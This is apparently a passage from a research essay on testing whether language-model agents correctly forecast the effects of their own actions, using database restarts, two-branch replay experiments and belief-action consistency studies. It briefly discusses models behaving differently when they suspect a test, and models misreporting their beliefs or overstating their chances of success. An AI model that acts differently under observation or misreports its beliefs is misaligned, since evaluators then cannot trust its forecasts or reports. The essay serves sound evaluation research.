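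*Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier study of self-attribution, reports that models forced to click a phishing link rated the click as 20 percent less risky than when they judged it in isolation. This suggests that they treated the forced act as at least partly their own. But Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models can often distinguish inserted text from their own.

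Asvin G. and Lindsey measured entropy, which is how widely a model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens. Entropy was three to four times lower when models continued their own text than when they continued text from elsewhere. To check whether the difference arose only because some models write more predictable text, they had five models each read all five models' answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. In OLMo-3, an open model whose developers released versions from each stage of training, the effect was absent after the initial training on text, appeared after the model learned to answer as an assistant, and grew with further training.

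Asvin G. and Lindsey also asked Llama 3.1 70B whether somebody had inserted the start of its answer. They gave it a vague request and inserted the opening of a specific answer. For example, they asked it to think of a food and inserted the opening of an answer about haggis. On the five topics where short insertions reliably triggered detection, the model assigned a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 to "prefilled". They then replaced the model's stored record of the vague request with its record of a request that named the topic, such as haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 on four topics and to 0.16 on the fifth. The model therefore seems to compare what it was going to write with what appears in its answer.

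This is better evidence than the risk ratings that a model can identify its own output, but it doesn't show that the model represents the output's effects. A model could recognise every command it has written without representing that one of them kept the service running. The lower entropy needn't involve any notion of a self either, since part of it comes from an internal measure of how surprising each incoming token is. The experiments used older models and simple conversations, and Asvin G. and Lindsey say they don't know how recognition works in an agent's transcript, where the agent's own commands alternate with logs and program output.

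### Finding out which command works

In the tests so far, the model could rely on training data about restarts. To remove this advantage, the evaluator can give it a simulated console whose four commands have meaningless names. One command lowers the number of stuck connections 80 percent of the time. The number also falls by itself 20 percent of the time, including after the commands that do nothing. The model tries commands, observes the number, then identifies which command works and forecasts what would happen if it used each one.

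A few trials can be enough. If the number falls three times in a row after the second command, the likelihood of this is 0.8³ = 0.512 if that command works and 0.2³ = 0.008 if another one does. Starting from equal odds, the probability that the second command works is

0.512 / (0.512 + 3 × 0.008) = 0.96

In the control, a second copy of the model gets the same console, but its readings are replayed from the first copy's session, so its commands don't affect them. If the second copy is just as confident that it has found a working command, the model's confidence doesn't come from detecting that the readings depend on what it does. A model also fails the test if it picks the working command no better than chance in the live version.

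*Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) describes a language-model agent that learns about business software in a similar way. The agent picks a record, edits some fields and looks for changes that it didn't make. If it edits the quantity in an order and the total also changes, it writes a rule connecting the two. The language model doesn't change, and the agent carries forward only these rules to answer later questions.

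To find such rules, the agent has to distinguish, at least in practice, between its own edits and the software's response. But the finished rules, like those in the administrator's manual, describe how fields depend on each other no matter who edits them, so they are general causal beliefs. To test for a self-causal belief, the evaluator would have to ask the agent what its next edit will change and then vary whether that edit reaches the record.

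### Can a model's answer about itself be trusted?

In all four tests, the model reports what would happen under some condition. *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), a paper submitted to a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that such reports are weak evidence of what happens inside the model. Under its definition, a counterfactual question is well posed only if the intervention it names determines the answer. The question is therefore not well posed if changes to the surrounding text can change the answer while the intervention stays the same.

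Suppose a model accurately reports what it would say if someone altered its internal state in a certain way. Another model could produce the same distribution of reports from the prompt alone. As long as the intervention stays the same, no number of accurate reports can distinguish the two models.

The experiment used three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers could push each model's internal activity towards joy, anger, fear or calm. They asked the unaltered model what it would say under one of these, after showing it example answers that belonged to another. They then measured whether the report shared more words with the wrong emotion's answer (a positive score) or the right one's (a negative score):

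| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.012 |
| Examples from the wrong emotion | +0.030 | +0.044 | +0.114 |

The misleading examples shifted all three models' answers towards the wrong one. When the models had to state correctly which emotion the examples came from before answering, the shift was no longer distinguishable from zero. Answers produced under the correct alteration scored between −0.75 and −0.96, so even Llama's shift covered only about 14 percent of the distance. Without examples, the reports barely leaned towards the right answer.

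These results concern emotions in small models, and they are better evidence about those models than about the question. "What would you say if someone pushed you towards joy?" has a definite answer, which the researchers found by pushing the models towards joy. The paper's main argument, that an accurate report doesn't establish that a model knows itself, is sound. A restart is easier to study than an internal state because the evaluator can define the intervention precisely and may be able to observe what follows. But a model's outage forecast could still come from whatever examples happen to be in the prompt.

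The paper's remedy works for actions too. The evaluator keeps the question fixed and varies the examples, and separately varies what the command does. The examples should come from an unrelated database, and the prompt should say so, since past restarts of the same database would be legitimate evidence. In the original case, the correct outage forecasts after the model's command are:

| | Examples in which restarts helped | Examples in which restarts did harm |
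|---|---|---|
| The command works | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The command is disconnected | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A model whose forecasts depend on the examples and not on the command is repeating the prompt's general portrayal of restarts. Most models' forecasts will probably depend partly on both, and the evaluator can report how much the forecast moves when the examples or the command change.

Even the correct pattern in this table could come from careful reading, because the prompt states when the command is disconnected. The console with meaningless command names avoids this problem. The evaluator can start two sessions with identical prompts and connect a different command in each. The sessions look the same to the model until it issues a command and sees a reading. If its forecasts then come to favour the connected command in each session, it must have learned this from what followed its own commands.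 Identifying the internal state that produced those forecasts would require direct access to the model's activations.

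## Comparing forecasts with outcomes when both branches can be run

Most published tests of agents' forecasts about their own work are simpler than these. An evaluator asks the agent how likely it is to complete a task, lets it try, and compares the forecast with the result.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models from late 2025 on 100 programming tasks. One agent worked on each task, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. The second agent gave its estimate before the attempt with read-only access to the code, at three points during the attempt, or afterwards with the finished patch. In a variant of the last condition, it had to search the patch for bugs first.

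| Model | Tasks solved | Mean forecast before | Mean forecast after | After a bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The bug search gave the best Brier scores, at 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26. But a forecaster who knew only each model's overall success rate, and gave that number for every task, would have scored better, at 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20.

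Confidence usually fell during the attempt. Claude's average forecast was 58 percent when a quarter of the attempt was done and 17 percent at three quarters, below its true success rate. The forecasts fell about as much in attempts that succeeded as in those that failed, so an operator couldn't have used the drop to decide which attempts to stop.

Seeing the finished patch didn't help the models tell successes from failures. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was between 0.53 and 0.64 before the attempt and between 0.51 and 0.58 after it. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, the drops could be due to chance, but AUROC fell for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch reassures the model reviewing it. A preference for one's own work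 doesn't explain the overconfidence, because Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 percentage points higher than its own.

Newer models also overestimate their chances of success. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared GLM-5.2, a large open model, with two 9-billion-parameter models on tasks in a computer terminal. Each model saw only the task description and gave its probability of success five times. The researchers measured the true rate by running up to 32 attempts per task, each in a fresh copy of the environment. On the easier of two benchmarks, the average forecast was 13 percentage points too high for GLM-5.2 and 22 and 38 points too high for the small models. On the harder one, the forecasts were 15, 24 and 41 points too high, in the same order. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the small models, gave an 88 percent chance of success on a task it failed in all 32 attempts.

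The wording of the question may explain some of the error. The prompt referred to success "in a terminal environment" but did not describe the software that would pass the model's commands to the terminal. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 43 percent on the easier benchmark with one such program and 25 percent with another, so no single forecast could be right for both.

### Foresight, easy tasks and long attempts

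Developers can train agents to make better forecasts. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, state with every action how likely it was to complete the whole task. Training rewarded each forecast using a Brier score based on how the attempt ended. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, this reduced the average Brier score from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054, depending on the version of the reward.

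Most of this improvement came from learning that success was rare. Successful attempts made up 5.7 percent of steps, so forecasting 0.057 at every step would have scored 0.054.

A high AUROC can be misleading too. Suppose an agent succeeds in nine of ten attempts at an easy task and one of ten at a hard task, and always states 0.9 for the easy task and 0.1 for the hard one. Its AUROC over all 20 attempts is 0.90, although it can't distinguish a good attempt from a bad one at either task. The length of an attempt causes a similar problem, because failed attempts often run longer. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the output had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86 in three environments, compared with 0.68 to 0.85 for the trained agent's stated confidence.

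Hathidara therefore also compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, first overall and then at the same step. Training in ALFWorld made the agent better at recognising early which tasks it would fail. The agent didn't get detectably better at telling which attempts at the same task would fail, though few tasks had both successful and failed attempts. In a second environment, TextWorld, it did get better at this in the first few steps of an attempt.

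### The branch that success forecasts leave out

These studies score only the branch in which the agent acts. For a programming task this may not matter much, because a bug rarely fixes itself and the chance of success without the agent is close to zero. But a database can recover without help. If a model correctly forecasts a 90 percent chance that the service stays up after a restart, its score is the same whether it puts the chance without a restart at 40 percent or 90 percent. Comparing attempts at the same task doesn't help, because the agent acts in all of them.

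The benchmark in *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published evaluation to a test of both branches. In one part, a language model predicts how a small simulated world will change if nobody intervenes, how it will change if the model takes an action, and how it would have changed if the model had taken a different action earlier. The simulator computes the true outcome in each case. A prediction counts as correct only if it includes both what changed and the new value. The score combines the share of predictions that were correct with the share of actual changes that the model predicted.

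Scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.59 for the model's own actions and from 0.23 to 0.59 for alternative past actions. GLM 5.3 Flash scored higher than Qwen-3.8 Flash on its own actions (0.49 versus 0.41) but lower on the alternatives (0.32 versus 0.42). Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are separable, which is a good reason to test both.

The benchmark's worlds are deterministic, so models don't have to give probabilities. The score also counts changes that would have happened anyway, so a model can do fairly well without knowing which changes it caused. Scores with and without an intervention aren't comparable, because models received feedback after their own actions but not when predicting an undisturbed world.

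Lee, Merrill and Karger's Freeciv test does score probabilities after an intervention, but that intervention isn't the forecasting model's own next action.

### A design that runs both branches

No published evaluation appears to ask a language-model agent for a probability with its action and one without it, and then run both branches many times from the same state. The following design for the database is therefore a proposal:

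1. Just after the alert, save the state of the server and the agent's transcript.
2. Open separate copies of the transcript and ask in one for the outage risk with a forced restart, in another for the risk with restarts blocked, and in a third for the event probability. Store the answers where the agent can't read them.
3. Restore the saved state 50 times and have a script restart the database each time.
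4. Restore it another 50 times and block every restart.
5. Restore it 50 more times and let the agent do as it likes.
6. Count the outages within the hour in each group.

In the third group, the agent chooses whether to restart the database. The evaluator measures how often it does and how often outages happen, so they can also check the event probability.

Researchers already use most of the techniques this comparison needs, but for other purposes. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) describes a system that tries an agent's candidate actions in separate virtual machines, all restored from one snapshot. The machines share no writable data, and the system compares their starting states before the first action. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) uses the same idea in a physics simulator, where one copy continues unmodified and the other receives a single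 change. The two copies are bit-for-bit identical until that change, so it must have caused any later difference.

A live server is harder to copy exactly. Restoring a snapshot can cut the server's connections to its users, and the alert came because connections were piling up. The restoration alone might prevent the outage in both branches. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a method for finding the step at which an agent went wrong, controls for this. Besides trying a replacement action, it restores the same state and repeats the agent's original action as a placebo. In the database case, the 50 free runs can serve this purpose. If 20 percent of ordinary runs end in an outage but only 5 percent of restored free runs do, the restoration is changing the result.

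### What the saved state fixes

A snapshot also preserves facts missing from the model's input. In the hidden-fault example, a model that wasn't given the logs should have forecast a 0.225 chance of an outage after a forced restart. But fifty restarts from one snapshot will show an outage rate near 0.4 if the snapshot contains the fault and near 0.05 if it doesn't, so the correct forecast will look wrong in both cases.

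The evaluator can give the model the logs, and the model should then recognise the fault and forecast the risk for that snapshot. Or she can collect many snapshots that look the same to the model, half of them with the fault, and run both branches once from each one. The average rates should then be close to 0.225 and 0.45. Using several snapshots is better anyway, because 50 runs from a single alert don't measure how well the model forecasts outcomes for other alerts.

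Something also has to vary between runs, because 50 runs from one snapshot will all give the same result if the server, its users and the agent behave exactly as before. The evaluator has to decide what to vary, such as the requests that users send after the alert, and should describe it in the prompt.

### Choices that change the answer

A script is the simplest way to impose the restart, and it matches the wording "an operator's script restarts the database". To test whether the model represents the restart as its own act, the evaluator would instead insert the command into the model's turn.

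She also has to specify in the question what happens for the rest of the hour, including whether the database agent may keep working. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's chosen action with an alternative by running both from a restored state and letting the same unchanged agent finish each run. If the database agent keeps working while restarts are blocked, it might find another remedy. If that remedy halves the risk to 0.30, the restart's effect is −0.20 instead of −0.50.

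The evaluator should choose the baseline for inaction before she knows what the agent did. Meng and colleagues base their comparison only on what happened before the decision, because a comparison chosen afterwards can make a bad decision look good. They also fix their predictions before collecting the results used to judge them, and the evaluator should do the same with the model's forecasts.

The length of the run matters because a restart may only postpone an outage. If a memory leak fills the memory again after three hours, the restart could look very effective after one hour and useless after a day. Checking the same runs after one hour, six hours and a day would show this, but this would require longer runs and a separate forecast for each time limit.

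Evaluators also need a rule for handling failed runs. *Procedural Exposure Bias in Skill-Augmented Language Model Agents* (2026) compares how many steps an agent needs after two different actions, using only pairs of runs in which both succeed, and notes that this leaves out differences in failure rates. Similarly, an evaluator who discards runs in which the server never came back would leave out the worst outages.

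Asking for a forecast inside the run is convenient but can change what the agent does. In *ANTE* (2026), a coding agent writes the result it expects immediately before each command, in the same message, and training uses the forecast to improve the agent. This suits training, where the forecast is supposed to influence the agent, but for measurement it is better to ask in a copy of the transcript and then discard the copy. The evaluator can check that the questions don't affect the agent by comparing how often it restarts the database with and without them.

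### How many runs

With outage rates of 0.10 and 0.60 and 50 runs in each branch, the standard error of the effect is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 50 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 50) = √0.0066 ≈ 0.08

About 95 percent of such experiments would estimate the effect within two standard errors of −0.50:

| Runs per branch | Standard error | Rough 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.26 | −1.00 to 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.18 | −0.86 to −0.14 |
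| 50 | 0.08 | −0.66 to −0.34 |
| 200 | 0.04 | −0.58 to −0.42 |

*ReplayRCA* uses five runs for each action, which is too few to measure the effect for one alert, though an average over many alerts can still be precise. Fifty runs are enough to distinguish a model that predicts an effect of −0.50 from one that predicts none, but not from one that predicts −0.40. Small effects need far more runs. The evaluator would need about 680 per branch to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between risks of 0.10 and 0.15.

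Where they can, Meng and colleagues use the same random events in both branches, which reduces the noise. If the same users send the same requests in both, and every outage that happens despite a restart would also have happened without one, the standard error with 50 pairs falls to 0.07. The gain is modest and requires control over everything that varies.

### Correcting the Brier score for chance

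The ordinary Brier score isn't ideal for comparing forecasts across the branches, because even a perfect forecast has an expected loss of 0.09 with a restart and 0.24 without one. With repeated runs, the evaluator can estimate how far each forecast is from the true probability, without counting the loss that comes from the outcome's unpredictability.

Let f be the forecast, p the true probability and r the share of n runs that end in an outage. The obvious estimate is (r − f)², but r varies by chance, so this is too large on average:

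Expected value of (r − f)² = (p − f)² + p(1 − p)/n

Boeken and colleagues subtract an estimate of the extra term:

Corrected Brier estimate = (r − f)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1)

The average of this over many repetitions is exactly (p − f)². It works for any n of at least 2.

Suppose the forecast with a restart is 0.10 and 7 of the 50 runs have an outage, so r is 0.14:

(0.14 − 0.10)² − 0.14 × 0.86 / 49

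= 0.0016 − 0.0025

= −0.0009

The estimated squared error is negative here, though a true squared error can't be, because the forecast and the observed rate differ by less than chance alone would typically produce. The runs therefore give no sign that the forecast is wrong. If the true risk is 0.10, a perfect forecast will get a negative estimate in about 63 percent of such experiments. An evaluator who averages over many items should keep the negative values, because replacing them with zero would raise a perfect forecaster's average from zero to about 0.0009.

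Now suppose 31 of the 50 runs without a restart have an outage, a rate of 0.62. The table compares a correct model with one that gives 0.10 for both branches and one that is too pessimistic about both:

| Forecasts with and without a restart | Corrected estimate, restart | Corrected estimate, no restart | Forecast effect | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.60 | −0.001 | −0.004 | −0.50 | −0.48 |
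| 0.10 and 0.10 | −0.001 | 0.266 | 0 | −0.48 |
| 0.30 and 0.80 | 0.023 | 0.028 | −0.50 | −0.48 |

An evaluator who ran only the restart branch would rank the second model equal to the first and above the third. The third model overestimates the risk in both branches but correctly predicts the restart's effect, so an operator could still use it to decide whether to restart the database.

Boeken and colleagues developed this estimate to deal with forecasters who steer a decision towards the more predictable option. It removes their advantage because its expected value is zero for a correct forecast of either option. In the example with the patch and the rollback, the forecaster still isn't penalized for lying about the patch if the user runs only the option she chose. If she runs both, the forecast of 0.20 for the patch, whose true chance is 0.50, has an expected error of 0.09.

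### Simulations, suspicious models and single events

When both branches are run in a simulation, the measured outcome rates may differ from those of the real system. For example, an evaluator might replay recorded user traffic on a copy of a server. Real users often retry failed requests, which adds load, but recorded traffic doesn't react to failures, so the copy may stay up when the real service would go down. A model with accurate beliefs about the real service would then score badly. Describing the simulation in the prompt reduces this problem, but the result then shows less about how the model forecasts in ordinary use.

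A model may also suspect that it is being tested. This doesn't change the outage rates when a script imposes or blocks the restart, but it can change the forecasts, for instance if the model assumes the evaluator has planted a failure. It can also change how the agent acts in the free runs. If the agent is more careful under observation and restarts the database in 95 percent of runs instead of 80 percent, the overall outage rate falls from 0.20 to 0.125. Comparing its restart rate in the simulation with its rate after similar real alerts would help detect this change.

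For recurring events such as alerts, an operator can randomly choose which alerts get a restart, group those for which the model gave the same pair of forecasts, and apply the corrected estimate to each group. This tests the forecasts only on average, because each alert still has one outcome. Many of the events that people most want forecasts for happen only once, such as an election or a company's decision to dismiss its chief executive. If such an event has no comparable cases, the forecast for the branch that didn't happen remains untested.

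## Whether stated beliefs explain what the model does

Running both branches shows whether a model's forecasts are accurate, but not whether the agent acts on them. A model could correctly say that restarting the database cuts the outage risk from 0.60 to 0.10 and then not restart it, because it didn't use those probabilities to decide. An operator who wants to predict the agent's behavior, or change it by correcting the agent's beliefs, needs to know whether the agent bases its choices on the probabilities it states.

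### What the decision adds to the report

Yamin and colleagues test this using only the model's answers. They describe a patient and ask the model how likely the patient is to have a certain disease. In a separate session, so that the stated probability can't affect the decision, they give the model the same description and ask it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. They then compare the stated probability and the decision with the patient's true condition, which they never reveal to the model.

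If the model's reported probability reflects all its information about whether a patient has the disease, its diagnosis shouldn't help predict who is ill among patients given the same probability. Suppose the model gives each patient in a group a 30 percent chance of having the disease, and the ones it diagnoses turn out to be ill more often than the rest. Then the model had information that its reported probability didn't reflect.

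In the database case, the evaluator should apply the test to a memory leak rather than the outage, because the decision can't change whether there was a leak before the alert. A restart lowers the outage risk, so knowing the decision would help predict the outage even if the report were complete. Suppose the earlier agent, which restarts 90 percent of the databases with a leak and 10 percent of the others, reads the logs in separate sessions and always puts the chance of a leak at 0.5. Half of all alerts come from a leak, so its reports are perfectly calibrated, but predicting the leak from them gives an average squared error of 0.25. Someone who also sees the decisions can predict 0.9 after a restart and 0.1 otherwise, which cuts the error by 64 percent, to 0.09. The agent therefore can't be basing its restarts on a belief of 0.5.

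The evaluator doesn't need to know what the agent wants. Preferences determine how likely a leak has to be before the agent restarts the database, perhaps 0.2 for an agent that mainly wants to avoid outages and 0.7 for one that mainly wants to avoid interruptions. But once the agent's probability of a leak is fixed, the logs have no further effect on its decision. Yamin and colleagues prove this for a broad class of agents that roughly maximise expected value, including agents that choose partly at random. They assume that the agent's preferences depend only on the action and the unknown fact. Otherwise, an agent that liked restarting after certain log entries could show any pattern of behaviour without any belief about leaks.

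An agent that reports random numbers and acts at random also passes this test, because neither its reports nor its actions contain any information. Yamin and colleagues therefore add a second test. As the stated probability of the disease rises, the decisions should shift towards actions that are worth more if the patient has it. Again, they don't need to know the agent's preferences, because they sort the reports into five groups and check whether any set of relative values would put every shift in that direction.

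A model that passes both tests behaves like some nearly rational decision-maker who holds the beliefs the model reports. This doesn't prove that the model holds them, since a sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and act consistently with the false reports.

They tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks. In all 16 combinations of model setting and task, the decisions contained information about the patient that the reports lacked. When they made predictions from the reports and decisions together instead of the reports alone, the squared error fell by an average of 15 percent for Llama, 6 percent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 5 percent for both DeepSeek and GPT-5 with high reasoning.

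On average, the gaps are therefore small for the stronger models, but not on every task. For heart disease, the reduction was 10 percent for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 22 percent for DeepSeek. In the second test, decisions clearly shifted in the right direction in nine combinations, and only Llama's decisions about children with fever clearly violated the condition.

A small gap may come from noise. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason several times about the same case and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A decision from a separate session is in effect a second noisy reading of the case, and two readings predict better than one even if both come from the same belief. An evaluator can reduce this problem by averaging several reports before comparing the average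 with the decision.

### Bets that contradict the forecast

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, looked for more obvious contradictions. They asked seven models questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had opened after the models' training data ended. They then gave each model $100 and the market odds, and told it to bet in line with its beliefs and maximise either its expected money or the expected logarithm of its money.

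Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.60 and the market price implies 0.75. A bet that pays $1 if the event doesn't happen costs $0.25, and its expected payout is $0.40 at the model's probability. The model should therefore bet against the event, even though its own probability for the event is above 0.5. It should stake the full $100 under the first goal and $20 under the second.

In every version of the experiment, each model chose the side its forecast favoured at most 79 percent of the time, and the GPT models often chose the other side more than half the time. Under the logarithmic goal, most models' bets were on average further from the best bet than a bet of zero would have been. Yet each model's choice of side under one goal correlated at about 0.9 with its choice under the other, so something other than the elicited forecast was guiding the bets fairly consistently.

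Most of the models could do the arithmetic. When the question was about a fair coin and the market price was wrong, all of them except Gemma 2 9B always bet on the right side. But this check can't detect whether a model mistakenly bets on the more likely outcome instead of the underpriced one, because neither side of a fair coin is more likely. In the example above, a model making this mistake would bet on the event and would still be acting on its 0.60 estimate.

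Some of the mismatch may also come from how Pal and colleagues measured confidence. In one version, they used the probability that the model would write "T" for true, which needn't match its probability for the event. *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) found a similar difference in open models from that year. The models could state that each face of a fair die has a one in six chance, yet they gave far too much probability to "1" when completing a sentence about where the die lands. Mondal and colleagues call the distribution over completions the model's revealed belief, but it could reflect which numbers are common in text. Token probabilities can't fully explain the bets, because the contradictions also appeared when models stated their probabilities in words.

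In another experiment, Pal and colleagues tested whether models give up uncertain answers more readily than confident ones, as a consistent model should. After a model answered a question, the user told it that the answer was incorrect, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer. They measured consistency as the rank correlation between confidence and keeping the answer, where 1 is perfect consistency. Over four sets of questions, the correlations were generally positive but moderate. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash were no more consistent than much smaller open models.

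Asking the open models to end their first answer with a confidence percentage raised the correlation by 0.19 when the researchers measured confidence by repeated sampling, but by only 0.01 when they used token probabilities. An evaluator comparing two models therefore has to measure confidence the same way for both.

Well-calibrated models weren't reliably more consistent. Across all the experiments, including one on when models use a search tool, consistency had an average correlation of 0.17 with calibration and 0.51 with accuracy on the task. These figures are rough because there were only seven models. But there is also a general reason not to expect a close link, since calibration measures how well a model's reports match events and consistency measures how well they match its actions. The model that answered 0.5 after every alert was perfectly calibrated, but its reports couldn't be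 used to predict which databases it would restart.

Pal and colleagues offer two explanations and think both contribute. The usual ways of asking may miss the confidence that a model acts on, and the model may have no single stable confidence.

### Three reasons not to restart

In the betting experiment, the researchers told the models what to maximise. An agent at work may have preferences that nobody specified, which makes its choices harder to interpret.

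Suppose that for the operator an outage costs 1 and a restart costs 0.10, because it briefly interrupts the service. In the original database case, a restart lowers the outage risk by 0.50, so it is clearly worthwhile. Three agents nevertheless leave the database alone:

| Agent | Believed effect of a restart | Weight it gives to an outage | Benefit of a restart to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts that restarts help | −0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
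| Hardly minds outages | −0.50 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Doesn't use what it knows | −0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |

For the first two agents, the benefit of 0.05 is less than the cost of 0.10. Their choices depend only on the believed effect multiplied by the weight, so the agent that doubts the effect behaves the same way as the one that gives the outcome little weight. Both will start using restarts if the operator lowers the cost below 0.05, so observing their choices at different restart costs can't show which agent has the wrong causal belief.

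The operator can tell them apart by offering a different remedy whose effect she states, such as a switch to a backup server that cuts the outage risk by exactly 0.50 and also costs 0.10. The first agent will use it and the second won't. To identify the third agent, she can announce that outages have become ten times as costly. The first two agents should now restart the database, because the benefit to each has risen to 0.50, while the third may still do nothing. (This assumes that the agents believe her and adjust their weights in proportion.)

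The distinction matters because the two agents need different corrections. Evidence that restarts work would change the first agent's behaviour but not the second's, because the second already believes they work. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) makes a similar point about honest and deceptive models. More accurate beliefs would help either model achieve its goal, but an observer who doesn't know that goal can't predict how the model will use them.

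The test that Yamin and colleagues use can't identify these agents either. An agent that never restarts a database passes automatically, because an action that never varies can't help predict anything. The test needs no assumption about preferences, but it can't show whether an agent failed to act because of its beliefs or its preferences.

### Separating belief from action in a grid world

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure beliefs and preferences separately. The open model gpt-oss-20b moved through a maze on a 9 × 9 grid, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole maze as text, reasoned, and chose one of four directions. The researchers recorded 3,194 decisions. They also had the model choose without reasoning in each of the same situations.

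They estimated the model's beliefs with activation probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a fact, such as whether the agent has the key, from the model's internal activity. They estimated its preferences by finding the values for positions in the maze that best explained its choices.

From these they calculated the agent's expected regret, which is how much worse its action was than the best action in each possible situation, averaged using the probabilities the probes suggested it gave those situations. It has two parts. The belief-action gap is the loss from not choosing the best action given its beliefs. The value of information is the further loss from not knowing the true situation.

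The earlier database example shows how the split works. A restart cuts the outage risk from 0.8 to 0.2 if there is a fault and raises it from 0.1 to 0.6 if there isn't. An agent that assigns a fault a probability of 0.5 expects a risk of 0.40 with a restart and 0.45 without one. If it doesn't restart the database, its belief-action gap is 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05. If it knew whether there was a fault, it could choose the better action in each case and reduce the average risk to 0.15, so the value of information is 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25. The total regret is the sum of the two, 0.30.

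In the maze, the averages were:

| | All steps, before reasoning | All steps, after reasoning | Situations new to the probes, before | Situations new to the probes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of information | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Total regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |

Reasoning reduced the gap even though it made the probes less accurate at identifying the agent's position. In situations new to the probes, they identified the exact position 35 percent of the time before reasoning and 13 percent after it. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the model's actions fit its beliefs better without giving it a more accurate representation of the maze.

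However, less precise beliefs can shrink the gap without any change in behaviour. If the database agent assigns a fault a probability of 0.9 and does nothing, its gap is 0.49. At a probability of 0.5, the same inaction has a gap of only 0.05, because the two options look almost equally good. The fall from 0.467 to 0.268 may therefore come partly from less precise probe readings. Okcu and colleagues also fitted preferences separately to the choices made before and after reasoning, so the two sets may not be on the same scale. Total regret fell much less, and hardly at all in situations new to the probes.

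In three cases, the model walked into a wall but correctly said that this direction was blocked when the researchers asked about the same position in a separate query. This is more direct evidence of a gap between what the model says and what it does. Three cases can't show how often this happens, and the separate query may have prompted the model to check something it had ignored while choosing. But at least in these cases, it could have worked out from what it saw that the direction was blocked.

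Changes of mind during reasoning rarely followed a correction of this kind. The researchers interrupted the model at many points to see which direction it preferred, and in some runs they also asked it six questions about its situation. In those runs, the preferred direction changed 682 times, and the correctness of at least one of the six answers changed with it only 14 times.

### Changing the text and changing the activations

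A probe can read a fact from a model's activity even if the model doesn't use that fact. To find out what influences the choice, Okcu and colleagues combined the maze position from one decision with the first part of the reasoning from another decision that had led to a different direction. The model then gave the direction from the transplanted reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the direction it had originally chosen in that position 0.13 to 0.17.

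Adding one sentence often changed the model's preferred direction. When the sentence said that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched if its preferred direction had a probability below 0.7, and switched 62.5 percent of the time if that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred direction in about 10 percent of cases.

Editing the model's internal activity had much less effect. Okcu and colleagues edited the activity at the last 12 tokens of reasoning, where a probe could predict fairly well how decided the model was. Pushing the activity towards a particular direction led to a decision in that direction in 3.6 percent of cases, no more often than a random push of the same size did. Replacing all the activity at these tokens with activity from another decision produced that decision's direction in at most 21 percent of cases. They note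 that other edits might work better, so this doesn't show that the model doesn't use the information.

The text experiments show that written reasoning affects the model's choice, but they don't show that a belief does, because the added sentence recommended a direction and stated no fact about the maze. In the database case, an evaluator could test for this by changing a factual claim in the agent's reasoning from "a restart would lower the risk by 0.50" to "a restart would lower the risk by 0.05" and leaving out any recommendation. If the agent then restarts less often, the written estimate is influencing its choice.

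All these results come from one fairly small model and one maze layout, in which the outcome of every move was certain. The model could also see everything it needed, whereas a database agent has to infer a hidden fault from incomplete logs.

### Do models have beliefs at all?

Some sceptics think it is a mistake to look for beliefs in a language model, because it only predicts which words come next. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet they came to track the truth about many things because doing so was useful. Tracking the truth may likewise help a model predict text.

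Herrmann and Levinstein are more sceptical about current ways of measuring beliefs. Promising a model a score for its answers may not give it a reason to be honest, and in 2024 they also doubted that models showed enough behaviour for anyone to infer stable beliefs from it. The second objection is weaker for an agent that runs commands, because an evaluator can observe many more of its choices.

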